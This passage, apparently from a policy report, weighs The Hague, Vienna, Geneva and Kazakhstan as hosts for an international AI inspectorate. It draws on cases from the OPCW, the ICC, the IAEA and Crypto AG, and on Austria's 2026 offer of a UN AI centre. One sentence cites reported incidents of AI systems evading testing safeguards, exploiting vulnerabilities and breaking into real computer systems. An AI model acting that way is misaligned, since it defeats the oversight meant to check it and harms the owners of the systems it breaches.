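In 2002 the United States forced out the OPCW's first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. American officials accused him of mismanaging the organisation and of acting without consulting its members. A first attempt to remove him failed in the Executive Council in March, so the United States called for a special conference of all member states. On 22 April, 48 of them voted to dismiss him, seven voted against and 43 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions did not count, so it passed with the support of just under half of the 98 delegations. Brugger (2002) lists many European countries and India among its supporters, and Russia, China, Iran, Brazil, Mexico, Cuba and Belarus among its opponents.

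Money probably helped the American campaign to remove Bustani. The United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, and the Acronym Institute (2002), a British disarmament group, noted reports that Washington had threatened to stop paying. Bustani later gave another explanation for the campaign. In an interview that Common Dreams (2013) summarised, he traced it to late 2001, when Iraq showed interest in joining the convention. Membership would have brought OPCW inspectors into Iraq, and their findings might have undermined the American case for war. The dates fit Bustani's account, though he is not an impartial witness.

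He also took the OPCW to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. In *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), the tribunal set aside his dismissal and awarded him damages, but he already had a successor. A 2002 article in the magazine Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General*, called the affair "one of the most traumatic episodes in arms control history".

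The United States removed the director through a vote of the members. The Netherlands, a US ally, had only one vote, as Austria or Switzerland would have had, so the choice of host does not explain the dismissal. In 2005 Washington also tried to deny a third term to Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General in Vienna, but failed because hardly any other government supported it. ElBaradei's backing among the members protected him, and an AI inspectorate that got a fifth of its budget from one country would be exposed to the same pressure anywhere.

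### The hire car outside the OPCW

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, who were preparing to break into the OPCW's computer networks. The officers had travelled on diplomatic passports and parked a hire car at the hotel next to the headquarters, with equipment in the boot for intercepting the organisation's wireless traffic. The Dutch seized the equipment and put the men on a plane to Moscow. The government did not make the case public until October, when the defence ministry's statement, published by ASDNews as *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), credited the Dutch domestic intelligence service and British colleagues with helping.

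Russia had good reason to be interested in the OPCW's work. The OPCW had just confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, and it was about to investigate a reported chemical attack in Douma, Syria. As a member, Russia could have received the final reports, but it would not have seen the inspectors' internal discussions or known which laboratories had analysed their samples.

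Dutch officials kept their promise to stay out of the OPCW's building, but inviolability could not protect the organisation from attackers who never needed to go in. The OPCW depended on its host having a capable counter-intelligence service and being willing to expel the agents of a nuclear power. Any host of an AI inspectorate would need the same, since a company's confidential test results would interest foreign intelligence services at least as much as laboratory reports did in 2018.

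NATO membership may have made the operation easier, because the British and the Dutch already worked closely together, but it was not essential, since Swiss intelligence also took part. The four officers had planned to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, where a government laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. One of their laptops had been in Lausanne in 2016, during a Russian operation against anti-doping officials. Swiss neutrality did not discourage the GRU from working there or prevent the Swiss from cooperating with two NATO members to stop it.

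### A court under American sanctions

US sanctions threaten the International Criminal Court (ICC), and the Dutch police and intelligence services can't stop them. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its 125 member states do not include the United States, Russia or China. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, also covers crimes that citizens of non-member states commit on a member's territory. According to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026), the United States rejects this rule and wants the court to try only nationals of member states.

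The dispute escalated in November 2024, when the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. President Trump authorised sanctions in February 2025, first against the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By the end of the year the United States had sanctioned eight of the court's 18 judges, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA condemns the imposition of US sanctions on additional ICC judges*. On 18 August 2026 it added the court's Japanese president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer from Senegal, bringing the total to 13 people. A week earlier, Human Rights Watch and three other organisations had challenged the sanctions in an American federal court (Human Rights Watch, *US sanctions 2 more International Criminal Court officials*, 2026).

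The sanctions freeze a person's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. They also disrupt the daily lives of sanctioned people in The Hague. Khan's bank closed his accounts. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, immediately lost the use of her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Officials told JusticeInfo, a news site that covers international trials, that an insurer might cancel a home insurance policy overnight. Some of these companies were probably stricter than the law required, because losing one customer costs them much less than a case with the US Treasury.

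### Microsoft and the court's email

The best-known incident is also the most disputed. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. According to JusticeInfo, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that nothing the company had done amounted to a "cessation of services to the ICC".

The two versions conflict less than they seem to. Smith was referring to services to the court, which kept its Microsoft software, while the report was about Khan's email account. Nobody seriously disputes that Khan lost his email after the United States sanctioned him. It is less certain who disconnected it, but the answer made little practical difference to the court. Although its archives were inviolable, the court had found that its correspondence depended on an American supplier, which has to obey American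 law.

By September 2026 the court had replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German package built from open-source programs, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), a Dutch news agency report based on the *Financial Times*. The court had also paid staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance. Nazhat Shameem Khan, a deputy prosecutor who is under sanctions herself, called these measures a "buffer".

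Replacing office software addressed only part of the court's dependence on American companies. A court official has said that over 90 percent of the court's work relied on them directly or indirectly at the beginning of 2025. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher in The Hague, cites that figure in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) and thinks it is nearly impossible for the court to free itself completely. An AI body would start from a worse position because it would also need advanced chips.

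### The position at the end of 2026

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ..." He also said he expected America's allies to join in, according to Lee (2026), in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*.

The Treasury softened the immediate effect with four licences, which Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) describes. One allows the transactions that keep the court running, for 180 days until 7 April 2027. The others cover information technology, the staff pension plan and the court's detainees. Washington presented the delay as time for diplomacy. Sexton points out that Washington can withdraw the licences at any time, and that companies will start leaving before the deadline.

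Banking is the hardest problem. The court banks with ABN Amro, a Dutch company whose largest shareholder is the Dutch state, but even the host government may be unable to guarantee this service. ABN Amro's division for settling securities trades has a large American business and made a profit of €298 million in 2025. If the bank keeps serving the court after April, Washington could fine it, prosecute it or even put it on the sanctions list, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions*. Lawyers disagree about how far the rules extend, and that uncertainty alone deters companies.

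The European Union could respond with its blocking statute, a regulation that can forbid European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The European Commission would first have to extend it to the measures against the court. The Dutch cabinet has told parliament that it would push for this if new sanctions seriously hampered the court's work. Campaigners want the Commission to act now. Sexton is rightly sceptical. A bank that had to choose between a European fine and losing access to dollars would pay the fine. Sexton would prefer the Dutch government to promise to protect companies that go on supplying the court, although a credible promise to a large bank could be very expensive.

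The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, admitted in November that keeping the payments going was "challenging" (The Hague Insider, *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms*, 2026). On 7 December the 125 members unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 states, including the Netherlands, to negotiate with Washington, but they did not accept the American demands for limits on the court's powers (van den Berg, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*, 2026).

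The court would probably not have been much safer in Vienna or Geneva. The sanctions are a response to its warrants and its claim to jurisdiction, which would have been the same in another city. Large Austrian and Swiss banks also need dollars. Austria could call for the EU's blocking statute, as the Netherlands can, but Switzerland is outside the EU and would have to write its own law. A neutral government might find it easier to ignore Rubio's appeal to allies, but an ally can ask Washington for favours, as the Dutch are now trying to do.

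The Netherlands has respected the court's premises and immunities and supports the court publicly, but it cannot guarantee that the staff will receive their salaries in May. Any institution that may reach conclusions a great power dislikes could face a similar problem.

### A uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA set up its uranium store in Kazakhstan so that a state could buy reactor fuel if its usual suppliers failed to deliver. Most nuclear power stations need low-enriched uranium, which only a few countries sell. A state that fears being cut off may decide to enrich its own uranium, but a plant that can make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The idea for the reserve and the first money came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private foundation in Washington.

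The agency's Board authorised the bank on 3 December 2010, and the agency then asked for countries willing to host it. Kazakhstan offered a site in July 2011. The country had given up the nuclear warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union, and it mines more uranium than any other country. It proposed the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the eastern city of Oskemen (Ust-Kamenogorsk in Russian), which had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years. An existing plant, trained workers and a railway mattered more for the bank than they would have for an office.

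Kazakhstan is not neutral, but it takes care to stay on working terms with several powers. It is Russia's ally, sells uranium to China and the West, and has cooperated with the United States since the 1990s on securing Soviet nuclear material. All five permanent members of the Security Council sent representatives when the foreign minister and the IAEA's Director General signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*. Russia had annexed Crimea the year before, so the powers were not on good terms, but they still agreed to put the uranium in the territory of a Russian ally.

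The donors also came from outside the old blocs. They gave $150 million, which the trade publication NS Energy reported would cover the first ten years of operation. NTI contributed $50 million with backing from the American investor Warren Buffett, and the US government gave nearly as much. The rest came from the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kazakhstan, which contributed mainly in kind, as the host.

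The agreement divides responsibility in a way that an AI institution could copy. The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, while Kazakhstan runs the storage facility. The IAEA describes safety and security as Kazakhstan's national responsibility, and Kazakh regulations apply on the site. Kazakhstan also has to meet the agency's safety standards and accept its safeguards. In Vienna, by contrast, the agency runs its own site. Nobody would expect the IAEA to raise its own armed guard for the Kazakh facility, so it had to choose a host it trusted to provide one.

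### Ninety tonnes and two neighbours

Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency also needed the consent of neighbouring countries. The Board approved a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015, at the same time as the host agreement, and the IAEA signed one with China in 2017. It then made separate contracts with transport companies in all three countries. A second route is a sensible precaution in case either neighbour closes its border. Austria and Switzerland, which are also landlocked, would be in a similar position if an institution wanted to store something there that needed a neighbouring country's permission to pass through.

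The storage building opened in August 2017. The first shipment, from the French company Orano, arrived in October 2019, and a second, from Kazakhstan's state uranium company, completed the stock in December. The two shipments totalled 90 tonnes, enough fuel to power a large city for three years, and were the largest single purchase the IAEA had ever made.

The stock is sensitive, though less so than its size suggests. If its enrichment is just under 5 percent, its uranium-235 content is:

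90,000 kg × 0.0495 ≈ 4,500 kg

By the agency's standard of 75 kg for low-enriched uranium, this is about 60 significant quantities. But a bomb-maker would have to enrich it much further, and Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant. A thief would also have to carry off steel cylinders weighing over two tonnes each. Inspectors can count and weigh the cylinders, so they would soon notice a loss. None of these protections apply to the weights of an AI model, which a thief can copy.

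### Who may release the uranium

The bank is a last resort. According to The Times of Central Asia, a member state can apply only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and comply with it. The buyer pays for the uranium, which lets the agency replace what it has sold. The buyer may not enrich the uranium further, process it, or pass it to anyone else without the agency's agreement, according to AsiaNews (2015).

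The Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions. The Board set them in advance so that it would not have to vote on each sale, since a state that had just lost its supplier for political reasons would not want to depend on another political decision. Kazakhstan has no say as host, but it has practical power because its guards protect the cylinders and its railway would have to move them.

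Russia, the United States and Britain have fuel reserves or guarantees. A country that has quarrelled with one of these governments might not trust its reserve, so there was good reason to have another under international ownership. The arrangement in Kazakhstan gives a buyer some independence from all three, but Russia could still close the shorter route to Europe.

The bank also has not faced a serious test. It faced a brief one in January 2022, when violent unrest led Kazakhstan's president to call in troops from the Russian-led alliance, but there was no reported effect on the uranium. No state is known to have bought any of the uranium, so we don't know whether Kazakhstan would allow a shipment to a country that Russia or China wanted to deny fuel.

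## Geneva's standing as a neutral seat in 2026

Geneva hosts more international organisations than Vienna. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and Switzerland will host the next global AI summit there on 21 and 22 June 2027. But since 2022 Russia has refused to regard Switzerland as neutral, and since 2025 UN agencies have been moving jobs out of Geneva to save money. Swiss politicians disagree about whether the two problems are connected.

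### The dialogue, the summit and the ITU

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025 for governments and others to discuss non-military AI. It can't make binding rules. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meeting in Geneva, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) AI for Good summit, and the second in New York in 2027. Geneva was convenient because many of the delegates would be there anyway. It is not the dialogue's seat, and the dialogue evidently doesn't depend on a neutral host, since its second meeting is in New York.

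The ITU is better evidence of Geneva's standing. This UN agency, based in the city since 1948, coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards for telecommunications. A Chinese engineer, Houlin Zhao, led it from 2015 to 2022, and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, succeeded him. Both countries clearly think the agency is worth leading, and its location has not deterred either. But the ITU does no inspections, and its members have a practical reason to cooperate, because they would otherwise interfere with each other's radio signals.

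The 2027 AI summit in Geneva follows earlier summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None of the earlier hosts is permanently neutral, and two are in NATO. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced the Geneva summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026). The government gave a broad outline of the summit in August, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

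The foreign ministry's stated hopes for the summit are general. It expects governments, researchers, technology companies and international organisations to discuss the future of AI and digital cooperation, and it wants academia, business and civil society to take part in debates about regulation. The Federal Council (2025), Switzerland's government, had already said it wanted Geneva to become a hub for solving the problems of governing new technologies. This approach suits a conference or a standards body, but an inspectorate would need governments willing to accept legal duties towards one another.

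When the FDFA describes Switzerland's role in AI, it mentions the summit, Geneva's standards organisations and ICAIN, a Swiss-backed network for sharing computing power. It does not offer to host a permanent AI body, whereas Austria has offered to host one in Vienna.

### Sanctions on Russia

Neutrality law neither requires nor forbids economic sanctions, so the Swiss government decides case by case whether to adopt them. The Federal Council's *Message concernant l’initiative populaire fédérale «Sauvegarder la neutralité suisse»* (2024) traces these decisions. In 1990 Switzerland, which was not yet a UN member, joined the UN's sanctions on Iraq. It first adopted EU sanctions during the Kosovo conflict of 1998–99, but left out the oil embargo on Yugoslavia because armies can use oil.

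Switzerland later chose twice to adopt only some of the EU's sanctions, to protect its diplomatic work. In 2011 it adopted only part of the EU's new measures against Iran, partly because it represented American interests there. In 2014 it was chairing the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Russia, and was trying to mediate over Ukraine. It fully adopted the EU sanctions tied to the annexation of Crimea, but otherwise only tried to stop people from using Switzerland to evade the EU's measures.

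In 2022 the Swiss government decided that restraint was no longer justified and adopted most of the EU's sanctions on Russia, citing the gravity of the invasion and Moscow's unwillingness to negotiate. It did not ban Russian media outlets, however. It also applied its restrictions on certain goods with military uses to Ukraine as well as Russia, because neutrality law requires equal treatment of the two sides.

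Despite these exceptions, Russia no longer considered Switzerland neutral. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the country "openly hostile", and its ambassador in Bern said that Switzerland had lost its credibility as an impartial platform. According to The Local's *Can Geneva still claim to be the capital of peace?* (2024), Russia also pressed its ally Syria to suspend the peace talks held in Geneva since 2016. In *Switzerland's neutrality. A perspective from Geneva*, Gatilov (2023), Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, called the loss of Swiss neutrality "a fact".

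For several years Russia negotiated away from Geneva. Its delegates met Ukrainians in Istanbul in March 2022 and again in 2025, and President Putin met President Trump in Alaska in August 2025. Russia did not attend the peace conference of some 90 countries that Switzerland held at the Bürgenstock resort in June 2024. It was also absent when American and Ukrainian negotiators revised Trump's peace plan in Geneva in November 2025. Two days later, according to Swissinfo's *How Geneva returned to the world stage* (2025), the US army secretary was meeting a Russian delegation in Abu Dhabi.

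Russia's choice of venues weakens its complaint about Swiss neutrality. It went to Turkey, a NATO member that had stayed out of the Western sanctions, and to Alaska, although the United States had imposed some of the heaviest. Moscow was apparently willing to go wherever it expected to gain something, and cited the sanctions to avoid Switzerland when it expected to gain nothing there.

In February 2026 the Russians returned to Geneva for talks with the Americans and Ukrainians. Switzerland had not sought the meeting, but all three sides chose the city, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Ukraine talks a boost for International Geneva*. The former foreign minister Micheline Calmy-Rey said that her country was acting more as "the waiter than the chef". American envoys met the Iranians in Geneva on the same day, and war with Iran broke out soon afterwards. The meetings show only that governments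 hostile to each other will still travel to Geneva, but that is most of what a permanent institution would need from the city.

For an AI body, China's attitude would matter more than Russia's. In May 2025 American and Chinese officials held trade talks in Geneva, at the residence of the Swiss ambassador to the UN, and averted a full trade war. China took part even though Switzerland had by then had sanctions on Russia for three years.

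### The neutrality vote

Campaigners close to the right-wing Swiss People's Party wanted to prevent Switzerland from adopting such sanctions again. They collected 129,806 valid signatures for a popular initiative, a procedure that lets citizens force a vote on changing the constitution. Their proposed Article 54a would have made neutrality "perpetual and armed" and banned Switzerland from joining any military alliance. Switzerland could have cooperated with an alliance only if another state attacked it or was preparing to. It could have imposed only UN sanctions on states at war, though it could still have stopped people from evading other countries' sanctions. The article would also have required Switzerland to use its neutrality to prevent and resolve conflicts, and to offer to mediate.

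Supporters of strict, predictable neutrality said it would make Switzerland a more useful mediator. They also blamed the sanctions for Geneva's decline. Swissinfo reported in 2025 that far-right politicians considered the loss of neutrality a bigger cause than the American aid cuts, and that they pointed to the Ukraine talks held in other countries.

The government replied that it needed flexibility. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis argued in the Federal Council's *Neutrality initiative* (2026) that neutrality does not require an automatic response to every war. In its 2024 message, the government said that mediators increasingly rely on political weight, discretion and experience with other cultures. The historian Stadler agrees with the government in *Does neutrality promote peace?* (2025) that good offices can succeed without neutrality.

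The government also argued that the new article would have barred Switzerland from joining NATO projects that train specialists to deal with cyberattacks. A host would be unwise to give up that kind of help after the Russian operation against the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. Stricter neutrality might have made Switzerland more acceptable to Moscow while weakening its ability to protect an institution from Russian spies.

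Geneva's government was more worried about sanctions than the federal government was. In December 2025 the Canton of Geneva (2025) supported a milder constitutional text that a parliamentary committee was considering as an alternative to the initiative. It wrote that International Geneva, the usual name for the city's organisations and diplomatic missions, would not exist without Swiss neutrality. It also asked the federal authorities to consider how non-UN sanctions might affect Switzerland's ability to bring countries together.

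The canton has a good historical case, since neutrality helped Geneva win the League of Nations in 1919, but neutrality may not be what keeps organisations there a century later. The canton's request was still sensible, because the federal government had weighed its sanctions this way in 2011 and 2014.

On 27 September 2026, 70.15 percent of voters rejected the initiative. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, Cassis said that this was "not a vote against neutrality" and that the government can continue as before. Mavris (2026), in *Neutrality as a strategy*, also takes the result to mean that nothing changes. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti instead quoted a Geneva deputy who thought Switzerland had missed a chance to confirm its neutrality.

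The vote mattered less for AI than the campaign suggested. The proposed article covered only sanctions against states at war, so it would not have prevented Switzerland from joining peacetime restrictions on selling AI chips to China if the United States asked. Switzerland would have decided case by case, as it does now. A Chinese official would therefore have learned little from either result about whether an AI body in Geneva could count on Swiss impartiality.

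### The Crypto AG affair

Crypto AG, a Swiss company based near Zug, did more serious damage to the substance of neutrality. It sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020, *The Washington Post* and the public broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

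A machine of this kind encrypts a message by combining it with a long stream of characters that should look random. In the rigged models, the stream repeated often enough for American codebreakers to find the pattern, but the encrypted text still looked well scrambled to customers. Iran became suspicious in 1992 and arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, who apparently knew nothing about the scheme. It held him for nine months, until the company paid about a million dollars for his release.

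The Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services found in November 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The Swiss service later used this knowledge. The committee considered it lawful for Swiss and foreign services to use a company in Switzerland to spy on other countries. It criticised the service's leaders for failing to inform the government properly, and held that the government shared political responsibility. The defence minister learned of the affair only in 2019.

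This was a worse breach of trust than the sanctions of 2022, which Switzerland announced openly so anyone could take them into account. Many governments had bought the machines because they came from a neutral country, and part of the Swiss state knew that the machines did not protect them from American spies.

The affair did surprisingly little harm to Geneva. Presidents Biden and Putin met there in June 2021, seven months after the committee's report. Perhaps Moscow had less reason to feel cheated, since neither the Soviet Union nor China had bought Crypto AG's machines. A new institution should have several member states examine its equipment, wherever the supplier is based, because a headquarters agreement does not cover a flaw in a machine that the institution has bought and installed itself.

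### Job losses and American withdrawals

International organisations employed 28,962 people in and around Geneva in 2024, according to Global Challenges' *Diplomacy Today* (2025). By May 2026 the organisations had cut or were relocating more than 3,000 jobs, about a tenth of that total, according to a Reuters survey of a dozen agencies and local authorities carried in TimesLIVE's *UN presence in Geneva shrinks amid waning funding and US support* (2026). The cuts and relocations affected about a fifth of UN posts.

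The UN children's agency, UNICEF, was moving about 70 percent of its 400 Geneva staff. The International Organization for Migration cut its staff in the city from 1,000 to about 600 and moved work to Thessaloniki, Nairobi, Bangkok and Panama. UNAIDS, the UN programme on HIV, faced possible closure. The human rights office was preparing to leave the Palais Wilson, which the League of Nations had vacated in 1937.

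Most of the funding trouble began with the United States, which was responsible for 22 percent of the UN's regular budget in 2024. By May 2026 it owed more than $2 billion in core dues, according to Reuters. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Future of International Geneva* (2026) puts its total debt at $4 billion in June, which probably includes peacekeeping. Other donors have also cut their contributions, often to spend more on defence.

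The Trump administration also left some of the organisations themselves. It withdrew from the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva and stopped taking part in the UN Human Rights Council, which meets there. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 more international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The list included the UN's trade and development body, which is in Geneva, but not the ITU. It also included UN Women and the UN Population Fund, which have their headquarters in New York, so the withdrawals were not an objection to Swiss neutrality.

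### The contest for Geneva's organisations

Swiss officials told the *Financial Times* that about 20 countries are trying to attract the jobs that Geneva is losing (article republished by Swissinfo as *Rival cities vie to ‘poach’ international organisations from Geneva*). They named Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Some governments have reportedly offered a fixed sum for every person an organisation moves.

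Several rival cities want only some of Geneva's international work. The WHO has proposed moving some headquarters functions to Lyon, which France is promoting as a centre for health. UNICEF is moving posts to Rome, and the International Labour Organization is moving some to its training centre in Turin. Spain wants Valencia to specialise in digitalisation and data, and Vienna hopes to expand as a UN city.

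Geneva's main handicap is its high cost. The UN pays its international staff there 89.4 percent on top of their base salary because living is so expensive. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said it made little sense to keep so many UN jobs in cities like Geneva and New York. Swiss officials answer that moving saves less than it seems to, because an organisation must then pay for new conference rooms and support services. They add that it would also lose close contact with the diplomats and other agencies in Geneva.

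The Swiss government responded in June 2025 with a package of CHF 269 million. The Federal Council gives these components:

| Component | CHF million |
|---|---|
| Urgent help for organisations in 2025 | 21.5 |
| Spending as a host state, 2026–29 | 130.4 |
| Loan repayments suspended in 2025 and 2026 | 38.7 |
| Interest-free loan over 50 years to renovate buildings | 78.0 |
| Total | 268.6 |

More than two-fifths of the package therefore consists of loans that the organisations or their landlord must repay. Parliament approved the plans in December 2025 but capped funding for 2026–29 at CHF 122.6 million (Swiss Parliament, 2026). The governance of new technologies is one of four priorities for this money, along with buildings, partnerships and the ordinary duties of a host. The canton and the Hans Wilsdorf Foundation, which owns Rolex, have added CHF 50 million over five years.

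This support is useful but small. The foreign ministry alone had spent about CHF 2 billion on International Geneva in the previous four years, and a host can't replace a country that pays over a fifth of the UN's budget. As Burkhalter (2026) argues in *The future of International Geneva lies in New York*, decisions in New York will largely determine how much of the UN remains in Geneva.

The organisations leaving Geneva are looking for lower costs and government subsidies. If the sanctions on Russia were driving them out, we would expect them to move to countries that had not imposed any, but Lyon, Rome and Turin are in EU and NATO countries that sanctioned Russia before Switzerland did. The far right's explanation fits peace talks somewhat better, because Qatar and the Emirates have gained work as mediators while staying out of the sanctions. However, Russia's return in February 2026 suggests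 that the damage to Geneva's role in peace talks was temporary.

The American withdrawals have cost Geneva money, but the loss of a member is worse, because an AI inspectorate without the United States would have no access to many of the most capable models, even if Switzerland paid generously for its offices. Swiss officials also say that China has become more active in Geneva's institutions as the Americans retreat. If this continues, Washington may start to see the city as a place where China has the advantage, which would damage Geneva's standing as a neutral seat as well as its budget. There is little sign of this so far. A State Department official told Reuters in 2026 that Geneva was still a sensible place for UN staff to meet member states, though not necessarily for the UN's back offices.

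## Austria's proposal for a UN artificial intelligence centre

Austria made its proposal as part of a campaign that two NATO members had started. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for governments and companies to keep the most capable AI models under human control. Austria was not among the first signatories, but five weeks later it offered to host the kind of institution they had asked for.

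### The Finnish–Norwegian call

The Finnish President's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) begins with recent incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and broke into real computer systems. It calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.

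Only the third request could lead to a new headquarters. It asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability that governments have agreed in advance to treat as dangerous. One example might be the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help.

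The wording is cautious, since "explore" commits nobody to anything and "enable verification" does not specify who would do the checking. The institution could send its own inspectors, as the IAEA does, or pass evidence to governments for each to judge, as the test-ban organization does. Convening states would be the easiest task to host, since it takes meeting rooms and visas, which Vienna and Geneva already provide. But somebody would first have to find out that a model had crossed the threshold, and most of the evidence for that belongs to the companies that build the models.

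The call had 22 signatories from 20 countries at its launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore, the foreign ministers of Turkey, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Eleven of the 20 countries are in NATO. Ireland and Moldova, both neutral, also signed. So did two non-neutral countries that already host international institutions, the Netherlands with the chemical weapons inspectorate and Kazakhstan with the IAEA's uranium bank.

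Switzerland, the United States and China did not sign at the launch. By 23 October, 33 leaders from 31 countries had signed, according to News.at, which did not name the 11 newcomers. Switzerland or Austria may have been among them. The United States and China probably had not joined, since the press would almost certainly have reported it if either had.

Two of the signatories pushing for an AI institution are NATO members. Finland gave up its policy of staying out of alliances when it joined in 2023, and Norway was a founding member. Neither seems to have had trouble getting Kenya, Kazakhstan or the United Arab Emirates to sign. A neutral state was therefore not needed to start the discussion, at least among countries that do not build the most capable models.

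### What Austria offered

Stubb and Støre invited leaders to an online meeting on 28 October. (News.at gives the date as 27 October, but the Singaporean and other Austrian accounts give the 28th.) AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the European Commission and 22 countries took part, so at least nine of the countries that had signed the call did not attend. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, presented the plan for a centre in Vienna, and Chancellor Christian Stocker announced it on X the same day.

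The centre would pool technical expertise to test what AI models can do and how they can fail, help develop standards, and support confidence-building measures. These measures, such as exchanging information or giving advance notice, make rival governments less afraid of a surprise.

The IAEA and the test-ban organisation, on which the centre is modelled, deal with physical material and distant signals, so they are not a close match for these tasks. Evaluating an AI model requires access to the model itself, either through the developer's servers or by holding a copy. The developer has to grant that access or a government has to compel it, and Austria cannot compel it for models built in California or Hangzhou. The two organisations do show that Vienna can support technical bodies whose members distrust one another, which may be the more relevant qualification for a host.

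The best-known supporter is Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has since warned about the risks of AI. On the evening of the announcement, he met Stocker and Pröll on the sidelines of the TEDAI Vienna conference. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who works at OpenAI, was also there, and part of the conversation was about how to attract AI specialists to Austria and keep them there.

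Pröll's office then published a statement from Hinton, which MeinBezirk.at's *Für Vereinte Nationen* (2026) gives in German. Hinton said that AI was developing faster than our ability to control it and that no country or company could manage the risks alone. He therefore welcomed every serious effort at international cooperation on AI safety and called the Austrian initiative an important contribution. His statement supports cooperation rather than Vienna in particular, since he gave no reason for preferring the city to Geneva or Singapore and did not mention neutrality. Stocker nevertheless called it "a strong signal for Vienna". Hinton's support will get the proposal a hearing, though he has no vote in the UN.

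Stocker argued for Vienna as the only UN headquarters in the European Union. The tabloid *Kronen Zeitung* also linked the proposal to Austria's seat on the UN Security Council (Frings (2026), in *Kanzler möchte KI-Zentrum der UNO nach Wien holen*). The Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September, so the seat gives Austrian diplomats regular access to American and Chinese colleagues who deal with the subject, but no power to create a new body against the wishes of either country.

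Almost everything else was undecided. The UN had not made a decision, and Austria had not published a cost or timetable. The government planned to spend the following months discussing the idea with partners in every region and developing it with the responsible UN bodies.

When Austria campaigned to host the IAEA in 1956, both superpowers already wanted the agency, so Austria only had to persuade them to put it in Vienna. This time it also has to help persuade the great powers to create the institution. But because Austria is proposing the institution itself, it can shape it to suit what Austria has to offer.

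### From writing rules to studying models

Within a month, Pröll was describing a more modest version of the proposal. Stocker said in his announcement on 28 October that what mattered was who writes the rules for AI, and that he wanted Austria to help write them. He was still talking about rules on 13 November, when Life.ru, a Russian news site that receives state funding, quoted him as proposing that the body that draws them up could sit in Vienna under the UN.

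Six days later Pröll presented a national agenda for AI in a speech called "Kipppunkt" ("tipping point"). The centre in Vienna is one of the agenda's 15 fields of action. In this version the centre would gather independent scientific findings, international experts would examine what powerful systems can do, and states would find a common basis for responsible decisions. Pröll suggested "AI for peace and development" as a possible focus. He no longer mentioned standards, and he ruled out new bans or regulation.

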